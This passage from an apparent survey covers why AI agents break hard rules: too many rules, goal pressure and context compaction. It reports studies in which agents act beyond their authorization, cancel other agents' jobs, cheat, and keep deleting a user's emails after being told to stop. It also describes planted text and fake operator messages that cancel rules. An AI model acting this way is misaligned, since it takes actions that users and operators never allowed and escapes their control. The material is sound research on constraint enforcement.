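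A rule can also conflict with a whole way of acting, such as playing ordinary chess. Atomic chess uses the same board, pieces and notation, but a capture also blows up the pieces next to it. In *Unpropagated Refutation in Atomic Chess*, Co and Konuganti chose 200 positions in which the best ordinary move is a severe blunder under atomic rules. They stated the atomic rule in full in the instructions to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which submitted their moves through a tool call. On average, the models' moves reduced their chance of winning by 2.1 to 4.6 times as much under atomic rules as under ordinary rules in the same positions.

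Sometimes a model worked out that a move was bad under the atomic rule and then submitted it anyway. In *Atomic Chess as a Counterfactual Benchmark for Quantifying Rule-Conditioned Generalization*, Co and Konuganti call this unpropagated refutation and, after reading the models' reasoning, describe it as the main way the models failed to apply the rule. This evidence is weaker than the scores, because a model's written reasoning isn't always a faithful record of how it chose its move. An airline agent would make the same mistake if it wrote that the customer had already flown one segment and then called the cancellation tool. Some robot agents also restate a rule and then break it.

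The chess comparison is controlled, because the position stays the same and only the rule changes. But models have also seen far less atomic chess than ordinary chess, so some of the loss could come from lack of practice. *Probing Policy-Level Memorization in Reasoning LLMs via Atomic Chess* (Co and Konuganti) found the gap only in positions selected because the two sets of rules conflict, which counts against lack of practice as the whole explanation. Performance also collapsed when the atomic rule was left out, so the models were making some use of it. More reasoning effort narrowed the gap but did not close it. The analogy with hard constraints is limited, because a blunder is bad but still legal.

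### Many rules at once

If an agent keeps each of 30 rules 99% of the time and its failures are independent, it will keep all 30 with probability $0.99^{30}$, or about 74%. This calculation also assumes that adding rules doesn't change how often the agent keeps each one.

Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, tested that assumption. She had 15 models write short texts under 1 to 12 rules, which she drew from a pool of 36. Typical rules were "exactly three paragraphs" and "do not use the letter e". A program checked every rule. With $k$ rules in force, average compliance with each one was close to

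$$72.0\% \times 0.922^{\,k-1}$$

This gives 72% for a single rule and 41% for each of eight. The models kept all eight rules in only 5.7% of texts.

Failures within a text were close to independent. The average correlation between the failures of two rules was 0.067, and the main exceptions were pairs that depend on the same feature, such as the number of sentences. The data therefore support the independence assumption but not the assumption of a fixed 99%. Claude Opus 4.7 had the slowest decline of the 15 models, at about 2.3% per added rule. Here is what would happen to a model that kept a single rule 99% of the time and then declined at that rate:

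| Number of rules | Chance of keeping all, each rule fixed at 99% | Chance of keeping all, with the decline |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 99% |
| 5 | 95% | 60% |
| 12 | 89% | 4% |

Extending the last column to 30 rules would give practically zero, but Vasileva tested no more than 12.

The table probably exaggerates the problem for a typical agent's hard constraints. As rules were added, compliance with rules about structure, such as paragraph counts, fell twice as fast as compliance with rules about vocabulary. A ban on a particular word was among the rules that held up best. With eight or more rules in force, models followed it at 89% of the rate they did when it was the only rule. "Never cancel a flown booking" is probably more like a word ban than a paragraph count, and most of an airline's other rules are irrelevant to a given cancellation.

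Some of the measured decline also has little to do with breaking rules. About half of the failures by GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Pro on feasible tasks were refusals. DeepSeek V4 Pro sometimes ran out of space for its answer. When Vasileva gave it more space, it began failing more than half the time at five rules instead of three.

Vasileva set the number of rules herself and checked that the larger sets did not contain harder rules, so her results are causal evidence that adding rules leads to more failures in this kind of writing task. Stronger models handled more rules. GPT-5.5 fell below 50% only at seven rules, while 12 of the 15 models did so at three or fewer. Asking a model to plan before writing made no consistent difference in the three models she tested this on.

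Giving the models five attempts per task raised the chance that at least one attempt kept every rule by at most 22 to 24 percentage points. Independent attempts would have raised it by 51 to 54 points. The gain was smaller because the models tended to fail on the same tasks each time, even though different rules within one text fail almost independently.

Vasileva also tested sets of rules that no text could satisfy. When one rule required a word such as "telephone" and another banned the letter "e", the models included the required word in 73% of cases and never obeyed the ban. Developers whose rules conflict can therefore expect a model to break the same rule each time, and that rule may be the most important one.

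Tool use shows a similar pattern. *CCTU* (Ye, Zhang et al., 2026) tests models on 200 tasks with an average of seven types of rule each, covering, for example, the maximum number of tool calls, the order of calls and the format of the final answer. A program checks each step and reports any violation to the model. The best of the nine models tested, GPT-5.2, completed only 18.2% of the tasks without a violation. Every model broke at least one rule in more than half of its runs. If all seven types were equally hard and failures were independent, a model that complied with each type about 91% of the time would still break a rule in about half of its runs.

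Scores are higher when they include runs in which the model corrected its violations after feedback. By this measure Claude Opus 4.6 reached 34%, the highest of the nine models, compared with 15% when only runs without any violation count. Extended reasoning had small and mixed effects, raising GPT-5.2's violation-free score from 16.0% to 18.2% and lowering Kimi K2.5's from 10.7% to 7.7%. Ye and colleagues noticed that some models, when reasoning at length, rewrote values that the prompt had specified. These results compare models on a fixed set of tasks, so they don't separate the effect of the number of rules from the difficulty of the tasks.

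Extra rules can make a coding agent's work worse even when the agent follows them. In *Constraint decay*, Dente, Satriani and Papotti (2026) asked coding agents to build the server side of the same website many times. The required behaviour and the 291 checks that tested it never changed. With the fewest rules, the agent had to use a particular web framework. Higher levels added up to three more requirements: a layered code structure, a particular database, and a particular library for communicating with it.

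Eight combinations of model and agent software passed more than half of the checks at the lowest level. From the lowest level to the highest, their pass rates fell by 30 percentage points on average. The drops ranged from 14 points for GPT-5-mini to 46 for Qwen3-Coder-Next, both running in the agent software OpenHands. Only the requirements changed between levels, so they caused the drop.

The 30 points measure how much of the website stopped working, not how often the agents broke the structural rules. A stricter score counts a run as a success only if the site passes every check and satisfies every structural rule. On this score, GPT-5-mini in OpenHands fell from 62.5% to 33.3%. More capable models did not reliably decline less. In a simpler agent program, GPT-5.2 lost 30 points and GPT-5-mini lost 28. Dente and colleagues did not vary the amount of reasoning.

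### Pressure from the goal

An agent may also break a rule because doing so helps it finish the job. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied how often agents go beyond what a user has asked them to do. They collected 44 real cases and expanded them into 286 tasks. For each task, they recorded the user's instruction, what counts as finishing, and one or more actions the user had not authorized. In one task, the user asks the agent to diagnose a programming error and lets it consult a forum, but does not authorize it to post there from the user's account.

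The test environment doesn't block forbidden actions, but the agent can finish every task without them. It can ask questions of a simulated user, who refuses any unauthorized proposal but doesn't volunteer the limits. The researchers ran GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 at low and high reasoning effort in three harnesses (the software that runs the agent's loop). Agents went beyond their authorization in 19.2% of the 6,864 runs. The rate varied from 10.5% to 26.6% across the 24 combinations of model, effort and harness. A judge model decided whether each run contained a violation and agreed with a human on 97 of 100 runs.

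Each task contains a trigger, a feature that might lead the agent to overstep. Of the study's 14 kinds of trigger, five appear in the user's instructions or settings and nine elsewhere, for example in files or messages. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) mentions vague limits, conflicting permissions, and an item just outside the task that also seems to need attention. The tasks come from situations in which agents have overstepped before, so the 19.2% figure doesn't estimate how often agents overstep in everyday use. It also doesn't measure how often they break explicit prohibitions, because in many of these tasks the agent has to infer the limit from the user's request. Agents would probably respect a clearly stated rule more often.

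Agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressure than under attack. In 87 pairs of tasks that differed in the type of trigger, they overstepped in 23.5% of runs under ordinary pressure and in 17.6% when the environment contained malicious instructions. Because the comparison was controlled, it provides causal evidence that the kind of pressure matters. The study did not compare pressure with no pressure.

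More reasoning made no overall difference to the rate of overstepping, which was 19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high effort. SmarterArticles reports that, in all three harnesses, GPT-5.6 Sol overstepped less at high effort and Claude Sonnet 5 overstepped more, but none of the 12 individual comparisons was statistically significant. The ability to finish tasks didn't predict restraint either. GLM 5.3, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 each completed about 95% of their tasks, but GLM 5.3 had the highest rate of overstepping. Agents that asked the user something before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the rest. This correlation may arise because asking prevents violations, or because agents ask more often in tasks where the limit is easier to notice.

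*Permitted but Unauthorized* (Kanchi, 2026) isolated the pressures more clearly. Two agents running on the same model each prepared a software release on a shared system. A written record assigned each agent its own release, but the system let either agent cancel or restart the other's jobs. Kanchi varied three things: whether an agent's reward depended on beating the other, whether its list of possible actions included interfering with the other's release, and whether the list stated what the agent would gain from interfering. The tools and permissions stayed the same. The table shows in how many of 52 episodes an agent interfered.

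| Reward | Interference in the list of actions | GLM-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either kind | Not listed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Independent | Listed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Independent | Listed with its gain | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Competitive | Listed | 6 | 20 | 3 |
| Competitive | Listed with its gain | 18 | 52 | 48 |

This is strong causal evidence because Kanchi changed only one paragraph of the prompt. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never interfered when the action was missing from the list of suggested actions, and always did when the list stated the gain and the reward was competitive. A developer can reduce such violations by keeping forbidden actions off the list and by not rewarding the agent for beating others.

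Leaving an action unlisted does not guarantee that a model won't take it, however. In a smaller test with a queue of security incidents, GLM-5 interfered in one of ten episodes when the action was not listed, although Kanchi writes that no model did. In the main experiment, the agent that started behind did not finish its own release in any of 1,247 episodes, so it may have had no realistic honest way to succeed.

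Two newer models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, never interfered in 100 episodes between them, including 20 that did not list the action. By comparison, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GLM-5 each interfered in nine out of ten episodes in the version of the security test that stated the gain. Kanchi did not vary the amount of reasoning and could not tell what had changed in training. Opus 5.5 showed signs of recognising that it was being tested, so its result is harder to interpret.

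When the newer models explained why they held back, they mostly mentioned harm and fairness. Only about 28% of the explanations mentioned that the other release or incident was not theirs to touch. A model that holds back because of harm or fairness might still take a forbidden action that seems to hurt nobody. Zhang and colleagues tested something close to this with 91 pairs of tasks that differed in whether the unauthorized action did direct harm. Agents overstepped in 17.9% of runs when the action did direct harm and in 20.8% when it did not. The difference was significant only for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

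## How rules disappear from the model's context

An agent can also break a rule because the rule is no longer in its context. This happens mostly in long episodes, when the software that runs it shortens the agent's history to save space.

### How the history gets shortened

The context grows with every action until it nears the limit of the context window. Most agent software then performs compaction, which replaces older parts of the history with a short summary. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure. After each reply, the software checks whether the number of tokens used has reached a threshold, typically 90% to 95% of the window. If it has, the software asks the model to summarize its work so far. It then starts a fresh context containing the system message (the developer's standing instructions), the summary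 and an instruction to continue.

If the threshold is 180,000 tokens, the fixed instructions take up 10,000 and each action adds 2,000, the first compaction comes after 85 actions. Later summaries draw on earlier ones, so a rule the user stated at the start survives only if every summary repeats it. If each summary kept the rule 95% of the time, the rule would survive 20 compactions only 36% of the time. Twenty is realistic for long tasks, since the OpenAI models that Salle and colleagues tested with a threshold of 160,000 tokens averaged 15 to 28 compactions per run.

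### Why summaries leave rules out

Salle and colleagues hypothesize that summaries lose prohibitions because the agent can continue its task without them. To finish a cancellation, for example, the agent needs the booking number and the refund method, but not the rule about flown trips. Tests of compaction can also encourage omitting prohibitions. *CompAct-Bench* (2026) counts a summary as successful if the agent then completes the task, so a summary that omits a prohibition can still get full marks. *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory* (2026) adds that a summarizer with no signal for which sentences are safety rules shortens them as much as the surrounding text.

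In real coding sessions, summaries dropped prohibitions more often than other kinds of instructions. Salle and colleagues used a language model to extract 269 instructions that users had given before a compaction in 44 sessions. The next summary dropped 6.2% of the instructions about what to build, 35.9% of those about how to work, and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone. An agent can often work out what it was asked to build from the files it has already written, but a prohibition may appear only in the original conversation.

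In a separate test, the user's first message contained three rules against cheating. Although the summarization prompt included an explicit instruction to keep constraints, the first summary left out an average of 0.92 of the three rules, and the tenth left out 1.93. Claude Opus 4.6 left out 0.51 rules per summary, and GPT-5.3-Codex left out 2.73. The missing rules don't explain why some agents in this test began to cheat, because the cheating started before the first summary.

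### The Governance Decay study

*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) measured how often compaction leads to violations. Each episode starts with a message that states a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company. Harmless work follows, then a request for something the rule forbids. The agent answers with a single tool call, and a program checks that call for the forbidden effect, such as an outside recipient.

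Five of the nine tasks use organizational rules that a model has no reason to follow unless someone states them. They cover outside email, a spending limit, the channel for status reports, the region for deployments and the language of emails. The other four use general safety norms that models often follow anyway, which prohibit destroying a production database, reading secret keys, disclosing personal data and disabling security controls.

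Chen ran seven models on all nine tasks, three times each, under seven conditions, for a total of 1,323 episodes. The four main conditions gave these violation rates per episode:

| Condition | Violation rate |
|---|---|
| No rule stated | 47% |
| Rule in view, no compaction | 0% |
| Rule stated, then history compacted | 30% |
| History compacted, rule re-inserted | 0% |

The violation rate after compaction ranged from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5. The last two broke the rules more often after compaction than when they had received no rule. Chen suggests that the summary made the forbidden task look like normal unfinished work, but each rate comes from only 27 episodes, so the difference may be due to chance.

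A judge model then checked whether the summaries from five of the models still contained the rule. Agents never broke the rule in the 90 episodes where the summary kept it, and broke it in 38% of the 315 where it was missing. Some of these episodes included planted text that steered the summary towards dropping the rule, which is also a risk for real agents. This comparison alone doesn't prove that the missing rule caused the violations, since a model that writes careful summaries may also act more carefully.

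Two further experiments address that problem. In the first, GLM-5.1 never broke a rule that was visible in an uncompressed history of 5,900 tokens. When Chen gave it a summary that omitted the rule, it broke the rule 60% of the time. The rate returned to 0% when Chen put the rule back into the same summary. The two summaries differed only in the rule, so its absence caused the violations.

The second experiment used one model to write the summary and another to act on it, with 15 episodes for each pairing on the organizational rules:

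| Summary written by | DeepSeek acts | GLM acts | Claude acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM-5.1 | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60% | 53% | 47% |

The summarizing model affects the violation rate more than the acting model does, since GLM's summaries kept the rate at 13% or below whichever model acted. Chen concludes that the acting model doesn't matter, but when both worked from DeepSeek's summaries, DeepSeek broke the rules almost three times as often as Claude did.

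Compaction raised violations by 50 percentage points for organizational rules but by only 6 for general safety norms, because models tend to refuse requests that violate those norms even without a rule. A developer who tests only general safety norms would miss most of the problem. The airline's cancellation rules are organizational, since without them a model has no reason to treat flown bookings differently.

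The effect of compaction also depends on where the rule is. In a test with three models, compaction added no violations when the rule was in the system message, which the software preserved. It raised the violation rate by 50 percentage points when the rule was a user's standing instruction, 45 when it was an entry in the agent's memory and 33 when it came from a tool's output. An airline that keeps its policy in a preserved system message avoids this problem, but a limit that a user sets partway through a conversation isn't protected.

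Chen deliberately kept the summaries short, so the 30% figure doesn't estimate how often everyday agents fail. Raising the summary limit from 15 to 300 words cut violations from 28% to 7%. Repeating the compaction four times raised them to 78%. Violations also appeared with widely used agent software. DeepSeek-V4-Flash broke the rules in 65% of episodes with a summarizing component in LangGraph and in 100% with an AutoGen component that keeps only the most recent messages, with 20 episodes run for each.

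But losing a rule doesn't always lead to a violation. In *Ghost in the Context*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) found no forbidden proposals in 90 runs across five models, even though the rules were missing or damaged in some of them. The final requests in those runs were neutral, whereas Chen's were for something forbidden, which probably explains the difference. Many tasks are also too short to trigger compaction. In the recorded runs that Santos-Grueiro examined, the history never filled more than about 11% of the available space.

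### The OpenClaw email incident

In February 2026 Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta, asked an agent to suggest which emails in her inbox to archive or delete, and told it "don't action until I tell you to". The agent, which ran on OpenClaw software on her computer, began deleting emails anyway. Willison (2026) reproduces her posts and a screenshot in which she tells the agent three times to stop while it keeps issuing commands. She had to run to the computer to stop it. Goldman (2026), in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, reports that the agent deleted the entire inbox, but the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* describes an attempt to delete emails.

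The compaction explanation is Yue's own inference, and she wasn't sure of the full cause. She wrote that the agent had worked well on a small test inbox, but that her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, which "lost my original instruction". Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her as saying she had deleted every "be proactive" instruction she could find beforehand but might have missed one. A lost instruction also doesn't explain why the agent continued after she messaged it to stop.

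*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) re-enacted the incident with the open model gpt-oss-120b. The researchers gave the model a similar instruction, compacted the history once it passed 100,000 tokens, and then sent a message such as "continue" that did not authorize any deletion. The agent deleted no emails before compaction in any of the 100 sessions, but it deleted some afterwards in 30 of them. It did so in 2 of the 25 sessions where the summary kept the instruction (8%) and in 28 of the 75 where it did not (37%). Compaction can therefore cause this kind of failure, although the experiment can't show that it did so in Yue's case.

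### Rules that weaken without being deleted

Compliance can also fall in a long conversation while the full text of the rule stays in the context. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) tested 12 models in a scripted debugging session. The models read eight formatting rules at the second turn, and the context never grew beyond about 35,000 tokens. Mistral Large 3 obeyed a ban on bullet points in 73% of trials at turn 5, 33% at turn 16 and 20% at turn 25, but it included a required incident number every time.

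Gamage attributes the decline to attention dilution, in which the model gives less weight to an early passage as more text accumulates after it. Gamage also acknowledges a rival explanation, that the model copies its own earlier replies. Each reply with the incident number gives it an example to copy, while leaving out bullet points does not. A reply that breaks the ban on bullet points may also encourage further violations.

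These results don't show that all prohibitions decay. Mistral Large 3 still obeyed bans on the word "however" and on the first person in at least 90% of trials at every depth, and Gemma 4 31B almost never broke any rule. Whether security rules decay like formatting rules is untested.

Other studies differ on how common the decline is. *SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models in 50-turn conversations and found that compliance with a single rule fell by 26% on average. Compliance also fell when every active rule dated from the previous 15 turns, so early rules dropping out of the context can't be the whole explanation. *When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (Zhu and Yuan, 2026) found that the average success rate of seven models barely changed, from 90.9% at turn 3 to 90.0% at turn 12. In 88.6% of the failures, the model could still state the rule when asked.

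Chen treats Gamage's decline as the same phenomenon with a different proposed cause, but neither deletion nor dilution explains all the results. The rules were still in the context in Gamage's tests, so deletion can't explain that decline. GLM-5.1 broke a rule 60% of the time when given one short summary, but never when the rule was added to the same summary, which dilution can't explain.

Researchers disagree about how much each effect contributes in long episodes of real work. Chen ruled out an effect of length for only one model, at 5,900 tokens, and Gamage tested longer contexts but only with formatting rules. The inbox experiment is evidence against strong dilution, at least for that model and instruction, because the agent waited for approval in all 100 sessions until compaction at 100,000 tokens. Re-inserting rules works, but this can't settle the question because re-insertion both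 restores a deleted rule and moves a diluted one closer to the end of the context.

### Putting the rules back

Chen calls this remedy constraint pinning. The software copies the rules into a separate store that compaction can't affect, adds them word for word to the context after every compaction, and checks that they are still there. The rule in each task took up about 47 tokens, less than 0.5% of a history of 10,000 tokens. Agents with pinned rules completed 99% of permitted actions, compared with 90% when the rule was only in the context, so pinning did not make them too cautious.

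Chen's method works only for rules that the software can extract as a quotable sentence, not for limits a user only implies. Wang and colleagues used a small language model to read each user message and add any rule it found to a list. The list captured more than 90% of the rules. Adding it to the summary raised compliance from about 54% to 93–96% on questions with two possible answers, where guessing would score 50%.

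The list also needs to be updated when the user changes a rule. Zhu and Yuan found that models followed the outdated rule in 74.3% of cases when the software kept repeating it, and in none when the software updated the list. Pinned rules can also become too long for the available space. When Santos-Grueiro tested this, software with pinned rules continued with an incomplete set in 25 of 48 cases without warning. Adding a check that stops the agent if the rules don't all fit eliminated these cases.

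According to Chen, pinning also fails when a recent message falsely claims to come from the operator and cancels the rule. Such messages raised violations from 0% to 17%, and labelling the pinned rule as one the conversation could not override reduced violations only to 10%. The model receives both the rule and the false message as text, so it can't reliably distinguish which has authority. Chen proposes a trusted channel for operator instructions, outside the context.

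Even without such a message, re-inserting a rule only restores the model's usual compliance. In the inbox experiment, the agent still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions when the user repeated the instruction right after compaction. Zhu and Yuan found that restating a rule fully corrected between 53% and 100% of failures, depending on the model. Chen found no violations with pinned rules, but 189 episodes on nine tasks can at best show that the violation rate is below about 1.6%. A re-inserted rule can make a forbidden call less likely, but it can't block the call as a check in code outside the context can.

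## Constrained decoding

Constrained decoding gives forbidden tokens a probability of exactly zero, which no instruction in the context can do. A program outside the model removes these tokens before sampling, so their exclusion doesn't depend on how much weight the model gives the rule or whether the rule is still in its context.

### The algorithm

*Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations* (2026) describes the usual loop, which adds a completion engine, a program that encodes the constraint, to ordinary generation. At each step, the engine tests every token in the vocabulary and keeps only those that can still lead to a valid output when appended to the text so far. The sampler sets the probability of all other tokens to zero (masking), rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1, and draws a token. The loop repeats until the sampler draws the end-of-text token, which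 the engine allows only after a complete, valid output.

Let $P(t \mid x)$ be the model's probability for token $t$ after the text $x$, and let $C(x)$ be the set of tokens that the engine keeps. The sampler then draws from

$$P_{\text{con}}(t \mid x) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{P(t \mid x)}{\sum_{u \in C(x)} P(u \mid x)} & \text{if } t \in C(x) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose an airline may refund a booking to the customer's card or as travel credit, but never in cash. The only valid calls are refund("card") and refund("credit"). Here is one run, in which the sampler happens to draw "ca" first:

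| Text so far | Model's next-token probabilities | After masking |
|---|---|---|
| refund(" | ca 90%, cr 10% | ca 90%, cr 10% |
| refund("ca | sh 99%, rd 1% | rd 100% |
| refund("card | ") 100% | ") 100% |

The engine keeps "ca" at the first step because "card" begins with it. At the second step it removes "sh", which would complete the forbidden argument "cash". Without the mask, this model would generate a cash refund request 89% of the time.

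Testing the whole vocabulary at every step is slow, so real systems take shortcuts. Once the sampler has drawn "ca", only one valid ending remains, and the system in *Breaking the Space Barrier and its Application to Language Model Inference* (2026) writes such forced text without running the model. In *Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding*, Li, Rahili and Zhao (2025) draw a token, test only that one, and draw again if it fails. Most first draws pass, and their method ran more than three times as fast as two alternatives that work out all the permitted tokens in advance.

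### Soundness and completeness

The engine tests unfinished text, but the constraint applies to finished text. *ChopChop* (Nagy, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats these as separate checks. A prefix check is sound if every unfinished text it accepts can still become a valid output, and complete if it accepts every unfinished text that can still do so. Decoding as a whole is sound if every output it returns satisfies the constraint, and complete if it can return every valid output with nonzero probability.

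Decoding is sound whenever the check on the finished output is sound, even if the prefix check is not. An unsound prefix check can let the model reach a prefix with no valid ending, but the final check still rejects any invalid output. An incomplete prefix check blocks some valid outputs. In the refund example, soundness means the model can never request cash, and completeness means both card and credit stay available.

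### What a grammar can express

Most constrained decoding uses a grammar, a set of rules that defines which strings are valid. The simplest grammars are regular expressions, which a program with a fixed number of states can check. Context-free grammars can also describe nesting, such as brackets inside brackets. An engine can have a sound and complete prefix check for both kinds. A developer can use a grammar to fix the format of a tool call, the names of the available tools, and the allowed values of an argument.

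But a grammar fixed in advance can't express the rule about flown trips, because a call that cancels a flown booking looks the same as one that cancels an unflown booking. Only the airline's database shows which bookings have been flown. The developer could rebuild the grammar before each reply, listing only the bookings that the flown-status check has cleared, but the guarantee would then hold only while the list was up to date. Kamath and colleagues' Agent-C instead combines regeneration with a solver, a program that decides whether logical conditions can all be true at once.

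A grammar can also be too permissive. When Nagy and colleagues asked CodeLlama-7B to rewrite a small program, it produced an English sentence beginning "Here is an equivalent refactored version". The grammar accepted the sentence because a row of words is also a valid series of function calls.

### Rules about what code means

Ruling out that sentence requires knowing which names the program has defined. Li and colleagues track this for sLua, a variant of the scripting language Lua in which every variable has a declared type. They split the grammar into small templates with blanks. Where the program requires text, for example, the system fills the blank with the variables and functions that exist at that point and can produce text. If several kinds of expression could come next, the system keeps a parser for each and drops those that the model's next words rule out. With some further limits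 on the language, every finished program also runs to completion without an error.

ChopChop lets developers write such rules themselves. It treats an unfinished program as the set of all its possible completions, removes those that break the rule, and checks whether any remain. Suppose the model must write a sum of odd numbers with an even total and has written "1+2". ChopChop forbids a plus sign next, because that would make the even number 2 one of the numbers in the sum, but it allows another 2, because the text could still become "1+221".

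Nagy and colleagues tested three small open models at five temperatures. One task was to rewrite a program as an equivalent one, with ten programs and two versions of the prompt. The other was to write TypeScript, a typed form of JavaScript, with 72 problems. The table adds up the successful runs over all models and temperatures:

| Task | No constraint | Grammar only | ChopChop |
|---|---|---|---|
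| Equivalent program, output must be code only | 0 of 150 | 0 of 150 | 118 of 150 |
| Equivalent program, code marked off from other text | 26 of 150 | 39 of 150 | 124 of 150 |
| TypeScript that compiles | 781 of 1,080 | 651 of 1,080 | 932 of 1,080 |

The grammar alone lowered the TypeScript score because it covered only part of the language, and the models kept trying to use the rest. ChopChop usually added between 50 and 230 milliseconds per token, while CodeLlama-13B took 81 milliseconds to produce a token on the same machine. ChopChop can still run out of time before it completes a program. No prefix check for TypeScript types can be both sound and complete. ChopChop uses a complete one, which sometimes lets the model enter a dead end.

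Some rules depend on the values a program will compute. *AGDecode* (Maghera, Arya et al., 2026) enforces three of them in C: never divide by zero, never follow a null pointer (one that points to nothing), and never read a variable before it has a value. It uses an attribute grammar, which attaches information, such as a type or a possible value, to each part of a program and gives rules for computing that information. AGDecode puts placeholders where the model has not yet written anything, then uses a solver to check whether they can be filled in a way that makes the program safe.

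When the solver times out, AGDecode's conservative mode rejects the token, so it never accepts unproven code but may block good code. Speculative mode accepts the token and relies on a later query to verify the whole text. Maghera and colleagues tested speculative mode with CodeLlama-13B on 77 C tasks. Depending on the temperature, 21.7% to 25.4% of queries hit the five-second limit, and the median query that confirmed a token took between one and two seconds. Queries were hardest in the middle of an expression. The "i" in "arr[i", for example, could begin a huge number of expressions, but few possibilities remained once the model had finished the statement. Checking at the end of each statement is therefore more practical than checking every token.

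### Rules about plans and robot actions

A household robot's plan must follow a format and respect the state of the world. For example, the robot can put a plate in the dishwasher only if it is holding the plate and the door is open. *Meta-Ctrl* (Yidou-Weng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) enforces both requirements with two automata, which are machines that move between a fixed set of states as they read. A token-level automaton checks the format, while an action-level automaton reads whole actions such as "open dishwasher" and tracks facts such as whether the door is open. A single automaton for both jobs would have needed 350 million states and 107 terabytes of memory for a typical task. Keeping them separate reduced this to 57,000 states and 1.6 gigabytes.

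Yidou-Weng and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B on 342 tasks in VirtualHome, a simulated household. The table shows how many of its plans ran to the end and how many achieved the goal:

| Constraint | Plans that ran | Plans that achieved the goal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.6% | 21.3% |
| Format only, by masking | 97.3% | 1.4% |
| Format and action rules, by masking | 87.5% | 81.7% |
| Format and action rules, with lookahead | 97.7% | 90.4% |

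When only the format was enforced, the model tended to write the shortest acceptable plan, which ran without errors but did nothing useful. Lookahead, in the last row, also accounts for how likely each token is to lead to a valid plan.

On a real robot arm, all 60 plans made with Meta-Ctrl were valid, and the arm carried out 51 of them. The other nine failed because of perception and grasping errors. Without constraints, 3 of 60 plans were valid. Meta-Ctrl takes its starting state from the robot's cameras, so a plan can satisfy every rule and still fail if the system detects an open door as closed. The rules can also be wrong; in BEHAVIOR, another simulated household benchmark, they rejected 17% of the reference plans. When no plan can satisfy the rules, Meta-Ctrl enforces only the format and no longer guarantees that the actions comply, although a developer with hard constraints would want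 it to stop.

Some robot models choose each movement directly from a short list, such as "forward 0.2 metres" or "turn 30 degrees". Yüksel and Aksaray (2026), in *Specification-Aware Distribution Shaping for Robotics Foundation Models*, mask that list. They write the specification in signal temporal logic, a language for rules about measured quantities over time. In their main test, the robot had to visit three regions within 180 steps, in any order, and stay out of the forbidden ones:

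$$F_{[0,180]}R_1 \wedge F_{[0,180]}R_2 \wedge F_{[0,180]}R_3 \wedge G_{[0,180]}\neg\,\text{Forbidden}$$

$F_{[0,180]}$ means "at some step up to 180" and $G_{[0,180]}$ means "at every step up to 180". Looking one step ahead is enough to avoid the forbidden regions but not to meet the deadlines, because a robot can drift too far away to meet a deadline long before time runs out. The method therefore needs a backup controller designed only to satisfy the specification. For each possible movement, the method simulates that movement followed by the backup controller for the remaining steps. It keeps the movements whose simulated paths satisfy the specification and rescales their probabilities. Yüksel and Aksaray prove that this gives the permitted distribution closest to the model's own at that step. The result is the masking formula above, with the simulator determining which movements are permitted.

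They ran three robot models with two backup controllers each, 200 times per combination, in simulation. Every run satisfied the specification. The unmodified models never did, but nobody had told them about it, so the comparison says nothing about how well they follow instructions. The models were also looking for a laptop, and the constraint made them less successful at that:

| Robot model | Found the laptop, unmodified | With constraint, first controller | With constraint, second controller |
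|---|---|---|---|
| SPOC | 81.5% | 71.5% | 59.0% |
| PoliFormer | 100% | 97.5% | 85.0% |
| FLaRe | 100% | 99.0% | 95.5% |

The proof assumes that the robot moves exactly as the simulation predicts and that the backup controller can satisfy the specification from the starting position. If a wheel slips, every movement may fail the test. The robot then follows the backup controller, with no guarantee of satisfying the specification. Robots whose commands vary continuously have no list of commands to mask, so they need a different technique, which projects each command onto a set of safe ones.

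### How masking distorts the choice

Masking also changes how often the model makes each permitted choice. In the refund example it produces "card" 90% of the time and "credit" 10%. Left alone, however, the model would produce "card" only 0.9% of the time (90% × 1%), "credit" 10% of the time and "cash" otherwise. If we discard the cash refunds and keep the rest, the share of "card" is

$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.01}{0.9 \times 0.01 + 0.1 \times 1} \approx 8\%$$

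Masking commits to "ca" before it takes into account that this beginning nearly always leads to a forbidden word. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) gives the formula for the correct probability:

$$P(t \mid x, \text{valid}) = P(t \mid x) \cdot \frac{h(xt)}{h(x)}$$

Here $h(x)$ is the probability that the model, continuing freely from the text $x$, ends up with a valid output. Masking depends only on whether $h(xt)$ is zero. *AdapTrack* (2025) shows how the error builds up over a whole output. Each time the mask removes tokens, it in effect divides the output's probability by the share of probability that was on the allowed tokens. For "card", that share was 1% at the second step, so its odds relative to "credit" were 100 times too high.

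*The Parser Already Knows* (2026) gives an example in which masking distorts the output even though the model doesn't favor invalid strings. A model writes five digits, choosing 0 or 1 with equal probability each time, and the grammar accepts 00000 and every string that starts with 1. Each of the 17 valid strings should appear 5.9% of the time, but masking produces 00000 half the time, because the first digit is 0 half the time and the grammar then allows only zeros.

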